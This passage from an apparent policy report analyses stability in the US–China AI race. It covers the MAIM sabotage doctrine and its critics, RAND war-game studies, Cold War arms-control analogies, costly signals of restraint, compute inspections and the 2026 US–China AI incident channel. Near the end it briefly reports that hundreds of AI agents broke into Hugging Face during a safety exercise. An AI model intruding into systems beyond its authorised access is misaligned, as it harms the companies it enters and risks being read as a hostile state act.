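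The power grid is of limited help as an example, because rivals may have left it alone for other reasons and because both sides would recognise a blackout. A vague threat can work when everyone can see that something terrible has happened and the only doubt is how the victim will respond. Under MAIM, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened.

The position of the line also determines how much time rivals have to respond. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it were faster, states could agree on an earlier line with a wider margin of safety. But an earlier line would be closer to ordinary commercial research, which would make false alarms more common.

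### Would sabotage work, and for how long?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. A state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Cyberattacks alone might not be enough, and a determined government might eventually put its computers underground to protect them.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two main replies. First, states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Second, defending against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that it would slow the project down. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Khoja adds that stealing a model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft destroys nothing, but it leaves two states with a dangerous system.

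Interrupting the supply of hardware would also be risky. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Rendall and colleagues already expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years while states work out a more secure arrangement. But if the threat alone did not deter rivals, even a few years' delay could require many acts of sabotage. If each act delayed a project by six months and carried a 5 percent risk of war, a five-year delay would take ten acts, with a total risk of war of about 40 percent. The scheme is therefore much safer if states rarely have to carry out the threat.

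### Would anyone threaten a nuclear power?

Rehman and colleagues think the basic threat is not credible. Mazarr explains that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that a government would start a war based on uncertain intelligence about another country's research.

The target can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could even reject MAIM openly by hardening its projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed red lines or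 responses.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that the threatened state would see sabotage as self-defence. But that view would deter retaliation only if the rival shared it, and a rival that believed its project was peaceful probably would not.

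A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is most credible when the sabotage is unlikely to start a war. A state might well risk covert sabotage that had a small chance of starting one, while a missile strike on a nuclear power would be reckless. But covert sabotage is easier to recover from than a missile strike, so the most believable threats may be the least effective.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project, because the risk of failure deters by itself. They also want early acts of sabotage to warn the rival that it has gone too far. But the victim of an unexplained malfunction may blame a software fault or the wrong country. A state that wants its warning understood has to let the rival know who acted, which makes retaliation easier.

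### Would the threat slow a project down?

A laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly. Mazarr argues that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack.

The following example shows how the threat could change the choice between a careful project and a rushed one. The careful project takes 12 months and has a 90 percent chance of keeping the system under control if nobody stops it. The rushed project takes six months and has a 60 percent chance. The table gives each project's chance of finishing with the system under control:

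| Chance of sabotage | Careful project | Rushed project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| 10% a month for both | 25% | 32% |
| 2% a month for the careful project, 10% for the rushed one | 71% | 32% |

Without the threat of sabotage, a government that wanted the best chance of success would be careful. If careful and rushed projects were equally likely to be sabotaged, it would rush, and the chance of finishing with an out-of-control system would be about 21 percent instead of 3 percent. The threat encourages caution only if careful projects are much less likely to be sabotaged than rushed ones.

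Hendrycks and Khoja intend the threat to be selective in this way. They hope that tying it to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, will push developers towards safer ones. But rivals would then have to recognise which methods a laboratory was using, which brings back the problem of observation.

Tan warns that better observation might backfire near the end of a race, since the trailing side might then rush to deploy. Arnold describes a similar danger, much like Schelling's reciprocal fear, in which a state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project may sabotage the rival's project first.

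The threat could also lead states to hide their projects to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an all-out race would encourage secrecy anyway, and that states would prefer mutual visibility to a race that both treated as an emergency. This is plausible when two states are roughly level, but a state that thought it could win would have less reason to want that visibility.

### What leaders would have to believe

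All these calculations depend on leaders taking superintelligence seriously. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, sets out the factors that could lead a state to attack preventively. Leaders would have to expect a large shift in power with severe consequences, and see an opportunity to use force effectively.

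Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, expect the change to be rapid, and expect the first country's advantage to last. A government that expects AGI to spread slowly, or expects to catch up soon, has much less reason to attack.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from this work that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also convince them that a rival's project was worth attacking. MAIM has the same problem, because leaders would threaten sabotage only if they already held many of the beliefs that make preventive war attractive.

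*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a major advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence of a link between beliefs and aggression, but people in an exercise do not face the consequences of a real attack, so their choices are weak evidence of how often leaders would order one. Bypassing those procedures is still worrying, since hurried officials would have less time to check whether a suspected project was dangerous.

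RAND has since designed Breakwater, a game about this problem, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). RAND uses the game to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks, military force or other unusual measures to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It presents the lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, not as estimates of how likely an attack is.

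### What governments have done

As of late 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM as a declared policy, and neither the United States nor China has announced a general threat to sabotage advanced AI projects. Governments may still plan such sabotage in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands would prepare to disrupt a rival's data centres even when the stakes were low. They probably would, but states prepare for many attacks that they never carry out, and a secret plan cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

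Some American analysts have gone further than the milder measures in MAIM. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a Washington research organisation, argues that in extreme circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, including before China has developed it. Stokes recognises that this could lead to a general war. The US government has not adopted his advice.

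In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that a state may treat data centres as legitimate targets, but it came after fighting had started and was not an attempt to prevent superintelligence.

Chinese views currently seem to fit MAIM poorly. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts of official thinking, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which widely shared models could bring long-term influence, rather than a sudden moment of strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to the danger of superintelligence as American ones. That may be true of individual analysts but not of the leaders who would have to order an attack.

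### A danger or a remedy?

MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice about what they should do. Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the two, and Khoja concedes that the paper could have been clearer. In his view, the prediction is that states can cripple large AI projects and will have reason to do so if a rival pulls far ahead, and the advice is to preserve that mutual vulnerability as AI changes.

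The predicted danger is real, but the claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading powers is too strong. States can probably disrupt each other's projects to some extent. There is much less evidence that their leaders see superintelligence as an imminent threat, and almost none that fear of sabotage has held anyone back. American and Chinese companies are openly pursuing more powerful systems.

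Sabotage may also become common without bringing stability. In a simple model by Root, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma and end up sabotaging each other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons" or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to prevent this outcome, and they warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from its rivals. Sabotage could be a safer response to a rival's lead than war, but only if it worked and the victim did not escalate.

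MAIM's success as a remedy depends most on whether states can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. If they cannot, they would attack the wrong targets, fail to reassure rivals that held back, and give careful laboratories a reason to hurry. The threat's credibility comes second. How long the damage would last matters less if the threat deters, though a threat of trivial damage would not deter anyone.

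Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead naturally to inspections and agreements, because each side would want to avoid mistaken attacks. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues instead that such cooperation will not arise by itself and will need careful diplomacy. The missile gap gives RAND's view some support, because spy satellites corrected that mistake without Soviet cooperation.

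The best case for some form of MAIM is that it could help enforce an agreement to limit AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but also think carefully designed deterrence might help states avoid racing. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a limit if nothing happens to a country that breaks it. If they had already agreed on the limit and allowed inspections, a threat to disable a violator's project would be easier to understand, and an attack would be less likely to hit the wrong target. The threat would still be against a nuclear power, so the penalty for a first violation would probably have to be much milder than a missile strike.

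## Measures that weaken the incentive to strike first

Governments can try to make striking first less tempting, but which measures help depends on what they fear. If they fear a surprise attack, better communication can make one seem less likely, and weapons that would survive an attack can reduce the advantage of striking first. These measures do little to reassure a government that expects its rival to be able to overpower it in five years.

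### Hotlines and notifications

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, in 1963, and first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Soviet leaders over the hotline that the aircraft he was sending were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

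A hotline helps only if both sides are willing to talk. In March 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Chinese operator refused to connect the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to Mao. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a leader who takes the call may not believe the other side when it denies planning an attack, since a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it.

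Notification can prevent false alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that officers who saw it on their screens would already have a harmless explanation. But the notice has to reach those officers. Norway told Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the radar crews were never informed, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

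### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Even if all 100 interceptors worked, they could stop only a tenth of 1,000 incoming warheads. Neither side could therefore hope to destroy most of the other's weapons in a first strike and shoot down the rest.

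Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union (later Russia) built a nationwide missile defence during the thirty years of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though the cost and the poor technology would have discouraged them anyway. The treaty did not stop both sides from adding thousands of warheads. Violations could also take years to settle. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989.

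In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, because he wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The treaty ended in June 2002. No arms race followed at once, and the American and Russian presidents had just signed a treaty reducing their deployed warheads. But Russia immediately abandoned START II. That 1993 agreement would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. The end of the ABM Treaty probably weakened stability, but the effects took years to appear.

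### Making the enemy's weapons safer

Schelling argued that a country can gain by making its enemy's weapons safer, since an enemy whose missiles could survive an attack has less reason to fire them on a doubtful warning. Governments have occasionally helped protect a rival's weapons from accident or theft. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the locks that guarded American nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. In the 1990s the United States paid for safer storage and transport of Russian warheads.

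States find it harder to accept measures that help a rival's weapons survive an attack. The superpowers came closest to doing so in June 1990, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that future arms talks should remove incentives for a first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one and by putting fewer warheads on each missile. START II would have done much of this, but it failed. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, while Russia kept several warheads on many of its missiles. The principle had always suited the United States better, because the United States kept more of its warheads on submarines, while the Soviet Union relied on large missiles in silos.

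The main objection is that a country gives up a way of limiting the damage if war comes anyway when it lets its enemy's weapons become safe from attack. The strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in 1980 that no president could credibly threaten a nuclear strike that was likely to lead to 100 million American deaths. They wanted the United States to be able to destroy many Soviet weapons and intercept others, partly to make its promises to defend its allies believable.

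Whether a country gains by letting its enemy's weapons become safe from attack depends on how much this reduces the chance of war. Suppose the country's losses in a war would be 600 if it could destroy much of the enemy's arsenal first, and 1,000 if it could not. If the enemy's exposed weapons create a 5 percent chance of war, the expected loss is 30. Making those weapons safe lowers the expected loss only if it brings the chance of war below 3 percent. The choice is easier when the enemy's arsenal is large and varied, because a first strike would then do little to reduce the country's losses.

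### After New START

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Outlook India notes that it also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the treaty was doing much less to correct misjudgements by the time it expired in February 2026.

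It is unclear what replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, and Russia says talks must take account of the British and French arsenals. France announced in March that it would no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

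Few people expected breakthroughs when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

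Without limits, either country could enlarge its deployed force most quickly by putting more warheads on missiles it already has. This would reverse the principle of 1990. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and adding warheads would make the silos more tempting targets.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

All these measures assume that each side could still retaliate. A state that expects AI to let a rival escape retaliation would want to know how the rival will use that power. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They call this a strategy of restraint, and see it as a way to protect the United States from a preventive war, not as a favour to its adversaries.

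A bare promise proves little, because an aggressive government would make it too. Costly signals are actions that make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the cost falls and whether later behaviour changes it:

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, such as spending money to show good faith | Now, whatever the state does later | An aggressive state would pay it too |
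| Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever the state does | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Tied hands, such as a public pledge | Later, only if the state breaks its word | The penalty may be too small |
| Reducible cost, such as assets placed in escrow | Now, but the state recovers it by keeping its word | The assets may be worth too little |

Suppose that a preventive war by its rivals would cost a state 200, and that an aggressive state would gain 500 by dominating them. A peaceful state might spend 50 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive state would spend 50 too, since it would avoid the war and later gain the 500. Rivals therefore cannot tell from this advance spending which kind of state they face. A penalty above 500 for breaking a promise not to dominate them would deter an aggressive state. But if AI raised the value of domination to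 5,000, a penalty of 600 would no longer be enough.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A state that no longer needs its trading partners or allies may not care much about its reputation with them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Putting assets in escrow is more promising because it doesn't rely on anyone's disapproval to enforce the commitment, but a dominant state might be able to take the assets back from the holder.

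Leaders can also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, since models of signalling usually assume that a state's intentions stay fixed. Even if Chinese leaders fully trusted the current American president, they would have to guess what a successor would do with far more power than any government has ever had. An assurance can last through several presidencies and still end, as the ABM Treaty did. President Nixon signed it and the next five presidents kept it, but the one after them legally withdrew with six months' notice.

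A stronger assurance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of domination. The United States could build AI systems that could not do the necessary work, such as designing new superweapons, or that would refuse to help with it even if the government ordered them to. A rival that was certain of this would not need to fear American intentions, present or future.

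Nobody can currently give such a guarantee. Developers can't reliably make AI systems refuse harmful requests, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A system that would not design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people used to build them. It might also help develop a successor without the same restrictions. If every later system had to inherit the guarantee, developers might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

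Restraint can weaken the incentive to strike first even if a rival is not fully convinced of it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy or subjugate others. The overall chance is 24 percent. If the rival would attack only above 20 percent, lowering the last figure from 80 to 60 percent would prevent an attack, because the overall chance would fall to 18 percent. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several imperfect measures, such as sustained diplomacy and instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

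Such measures would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A pledge by the US government would reassure China less if American companies seemed free to ignore it.

Costly promises are the most direct answer to the fear of the other side's lead, but they are weakest in the most important case. If everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, a few such promises would probably not persuade a rival to accept it. They could help earlier, while the rival was still unsure whether this would happen.

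### Preparing to live with a rival's lead

A state can also reduce its fear by making sure it could survive falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

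Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr does not expect such promises to be enough, so he combines them with close intelligence on the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad protection of society against AI attacks and accidents. He would also disperse, hide and harden data centres, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape it.

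Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. AI might become superhuman at programming years before it can transform weapons manufacturing, which would give the other side time to respond. No single moment would then offer one country complete dominance, so attacking to prevent such a moment would make little sense. Mazarr thinks a series of smaller dangers is more likely, including AI systems that cause harm on their own and terrorists who use AI to make pathogens. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still act on that belief.

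Making an AI project more resilient removes some of a rival's incentive to attack it. In an earlier example, a rival expected to lose 125 by waiting. Sabotage that halved the danger was worth about 62 to it, more than the 50 it expected to lose from a resulting war. If the project dispersed its data centres so that sabotage could reduce the danger by only a fifth, sabotage would be worth 25, less than the expected loss from war. But the rival would still expect to lose 125 by waiting, so it might choose a heavier attack or act before the data centres were dispersed.

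Protecting the means of retaliation has no such drawback, because a rival that can still retaliate has less to fear from anyone's AI. The difficulty is that AI could advance faster than this protection can be built. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on finding submarines ten times faster by 2030. A decade of research at that speed would equal a century at the old pace, and it would be complete before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows why a defence that takes decades to build may not be enough. Cheaper measures, such as decoys and less predictable patrols, could be in place much sooner.

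### Inspections and the monitoring of computing power

Neither the superpowers' hotline nor their arms limits could show a government whether a rival was secretly ahead. New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and they inspected submarines in port, so they did not learn where the boats would hide at sea. AI has fewer things to count, and the most practical are probably the specialised chips that train large models, since few companies make the best ones and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity.

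Patell and Guest note that inspectors would have to show that the AI systems they knew about lacked dangerous abilities or would not use them, and that no other systems existed. Both are hard to prove. If inspectors could account for 97 percent of a country's million advanced chips, the missing 30,000 could do in ten months what 100,000 could do in three. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the missing chips could finish the same work in just over three months. Limits on computing power would therefore have to be tightened regularly, and a small number of missing chips would become more serious every year.

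Chips could also carry built-in devices that enforce limits or prove what the chips have been used for. These might let a country show that it was keeping an agreement without handing over its models. The most flexible version of these devices may need several years of development, according to a technical report that Patell and Guest cite.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that inspections thorough enough to detect cheating can also expose the inspected country to attack. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The location of a large AI data centre is seldom secret, but an inspection might reveal its weak points or help a rival copy a model. Hiding and dispersing data centres, as Mazarr suggests, would make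 them safer from attack but harder to inspect.

Accurate information can also provoke an attack. Suppose a state will attack if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be close to dominance. If it currently puts the chance at 30 percent, it will wait. Perfect inspections would then have a 30 percent chance of revealing that the rival is close and triggering an attack. But if the state already puts the chance at 60 percent, it will attack unless inspections prevent it, and there is a 40 percent chance that they will reveal that the rival is not close. Inspections are therefore most useful against exaggerated fears like those of the missile gap. If one side really is close to dominance, they could make matters worse unless the two sides have already agreed on what to do in that case.

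### Human control and the US–China channel

Official steps so far have dealt mainly with accidents. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022, two years before the agreement between Biden and Xi, that people would keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control, so exactly what China promised is uncertain.

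Such pledges rule out a fully automatic doomsday machine, but neither side can easily check that the other keeps them. The pledges also allow a person to approve an attack based on an AI system's warning. An officer with five minutes to decide and no other source of information might add little judgement of their own.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls them talks on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers simply to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before travelling to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent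 misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

The channel could matter if an AI system did something that looked like an act of war. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick explanation, if China believed it, could prevent retaliation, much as Johnson's message did in 1967.

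The United States and China still have much work to do on their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

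Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could support. He said the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither government has offered to limit its own progress. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.
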